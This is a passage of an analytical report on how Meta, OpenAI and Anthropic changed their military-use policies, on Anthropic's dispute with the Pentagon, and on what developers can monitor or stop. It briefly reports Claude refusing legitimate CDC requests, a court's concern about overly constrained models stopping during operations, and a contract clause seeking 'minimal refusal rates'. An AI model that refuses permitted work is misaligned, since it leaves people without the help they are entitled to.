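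Meta's 2024 and 2025 exceptions were for Llama, and the FAQ procedure for requesting one also mentions only Llama. The exceptions may not apply to a Muse model that has its own restrictions. Meta could easily extend them, and its earlier decisions suggest it would be willing to.

It is unclear how much the US military still uses Llama. According to Fortune (2026), GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce, had 1.7 million users by September 2026 and offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Air Force's Personnel Center lists the same three in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, so this is one of the few points with an official record. Meta was also not among the seven companies DW named in its report on the Pentagon's deals for classified networks.

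These lists probably understate the use of Llama. The Personnel Center says GenAI.mil's Gemini is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, whereas officials were trying Defense Llama on classified systems. A contractor that downloaded Llama in 2024 can also keep running it inside another product without a new Pentagon agreement. But most military staff who open a chatbot at work now probably use one from Meta's competitors, which host their models and can therefore enforce their rules better than Meta can.

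## How did OpenAI and Anthropic change their rules, and which limits held?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both relaxed their rules on military use some months before Meta made its exception for Llama. OpenAI changed its rule for everyone, while Anthropic kept its general rule and exempted selected agencies, much as Meta later did. By early 2026, OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with a few stated limits. Anthropic was willing by then to give up all but two of its restrictions, and when it refused to drop those, the Pentagon excluded its products.

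### The changes of 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The new version still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military.

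Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He later added that it hoped to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The later explanation is more convincing, because deleting a plain ban does not make a policy clearer.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. Much of what armies do is lawful, and she expected the errors and biases of language models to lead to civilian deaths. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, thought that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support command and control systems, which she regarded as part of the weapon. Her objection is hard to answer, because even a model that only summarises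 drone footage may lead a commander to order a strike.

In June 2024, Anthropic announced "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for selected government agencies, because it wanted its terms to fit the missions and legal powers of governments. The agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for purposes such as combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activities. Anthropic argued that early warning would give diplomats time to prevent or deter an attack. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons.

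Suchman's objection also applies to Anthropic's exceptions. An analyst who uses Claude to find where a foreign army is gathering produces both a warning for diplomats and a list of possible targets. But Anthropic told the public more than Meta did, because it named the uses it allowed and those it still forbade.

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon went further, allowing offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit Anthropic later brought.

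### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records about the agreements, which The Intercept obtained after suing for them. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics to "warfighting". They worked with the Pentagon much more closely than Meta, which mostly let others build on Llama. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so they are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what the companies delivered.

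Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an updated version of OpenAI's contract includes a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, so it is unclear what OpenAI signed. By OpenAI's own account, though, the Pentagon proposed the clause. The Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for a model that refused less, whereas Scale AI could reduce Llama's refusals itself by fine-tuning it.

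In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some of the companies were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been "irresponsible" to rely on one partner, plainly meaning Anthropic.

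Meta was in neither group. Its absence in May is a little surprising, because Michael said he had sought open-source models as well as proprietary ones. He called this "a new effort here at the department", although Meta had offered it Llama eighteen months earlier. The remark suggests that the Pentagon's leadership did not consider Llama an established part of its systems.

### Anthropic's two limits

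In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", a standard under which the law, not the developer's policy, limits how the military may use a model. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

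Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

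He objected to surveillance on principle. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that permits all lawful uses does not prevent this, because buying the records is lawful.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not set military policy. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits, which would be unworkable during a missile attack. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought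 any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Michael's account describes an offer to make exceptions to that policy.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, because voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance but have no such power over Amodei. Anthropic accepted this much, since it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But the argument is not evidence that current models can safely control weapons, and the gap in surveillance law will remain until Congress closes it.

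Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

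### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also quotes the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes".

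The contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause might forbid less. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when they signed it. One sentence cites a Pentagon directive by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control gives no date, so the published passages do not show whether later policy changes would apply.

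OpenAI relies partly on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is probably right for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a data centre.

The first version of the surveillance clause was also loose. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so a military office could have bought phone location records, used the model to follow a group of American protesters, and argued that the purchase was legal and the search had limits. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. That would rule out the protester search and closes much of the gap Amodei had described. A search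 aimed at a foreign suspect that also collected information on Americans might still be allowed, because the ban covers only intentional surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Three days after breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a written limit on one of the two disputed uses. It may have found this easier because the new clause begins by referring to existing law and because, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. The Pentagon could present the clause as a description of the law, whereas Anthropic had openly asked for more than the law required. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. Amodei, however, called OpenAI's safety arrangements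 "safety theater" in an internal memo that became public in March.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Section 3252 of the US military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic was not such an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it. Her most persuasive evidence was the government's own conduct. The day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". By spring, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly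 using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that it requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no off switch for Claude, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version indefinitely. Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"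 during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" referred to deceptive and subversive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Her reading of the list seems more natural than Katsas's, which is also very broad, because every developer shapes its next model through training. OpenAI has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had, since it runs and updates the filters around its models. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

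The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. They conflict on motive, because Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a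 rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the matter as ongoing in mid-November.

Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon might not return to Claude, because neither lawsuit could oblige it to buy from Anthropic again. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

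### What can a developer see or stop?

| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | November 2024; more allies in September 2025 | January 2024; agreement in February 2026, amended in March | June 2024; looser terms by January 2026 |
| **Instrument** | Exception to the Llama policy for named governments and their suppliers | Deletion from the general policy, then a contract | Contractual exceptions for selected agencies |
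| **What stayed forbidden** | All military use by everyone else; limits on exempted users unclear | In 2024, weapons; in the 2026 contract, deliberate domestic surveillance and some uses in autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | In 2024, weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations; in 2026, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| **What the developer can see or stop** | Nothing on a downloaded copy | By its own account, it can run filters, check for breaches and end the contract | No view of military prompts and no means to stop a deployed model; it can withhold new versions |
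| **Position in December 2026** | Exception still in place; not among the eight companies | Supplies GenAI.mil and has an agreement for classified networks | Excluded under the 2018 law; has asked for a rehearing |

A company that hosts its own model can monitor its use or cut it off if the contract allows, which Meta can't do with a downloaded copy of Llama. OpenAI built its agreement around this control. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety filters, involves its own security-cleared staff, and can independently verify whether the Pentagon respects its red lines. No outside evidence yet shows how well this works on a classified network.

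Claude is also a proprietary model, but for military work Anthropic supplied it to the Pentagon or a contractor, and others ran it. According to evidence in the Northern District of California that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was in place. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Its two limits were therefore contractual promises that it could enforce little better than Meta could enforce its rules for a downloaded Llama. But Anthropic did know who its customers were, and it could refuse to supply the next model.

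A model trained to refuse certain requests will do so even on a closed network, but it can also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy.

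Claude had been running inside Maven, the system Palantir supplies to the military, which US forces reportedly used to help choose targets in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The Next Web reported in June 2026, in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. He also said that a human makes the final decision. The court record makes his statement believable, although a chief executive has an obvious interest in not knowing. If Anthropic could not see the prompts, it could not have known from its own systems whether anyone had used Claude to select the school.

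Anthropic could still ask how the military used Claude. After the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, one of its executives reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to exclude the company, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask. OpenAI's staff with security clearances may be better placed to learn how the military uses a model, but secrecy rules would probably prevent them from telling the public.
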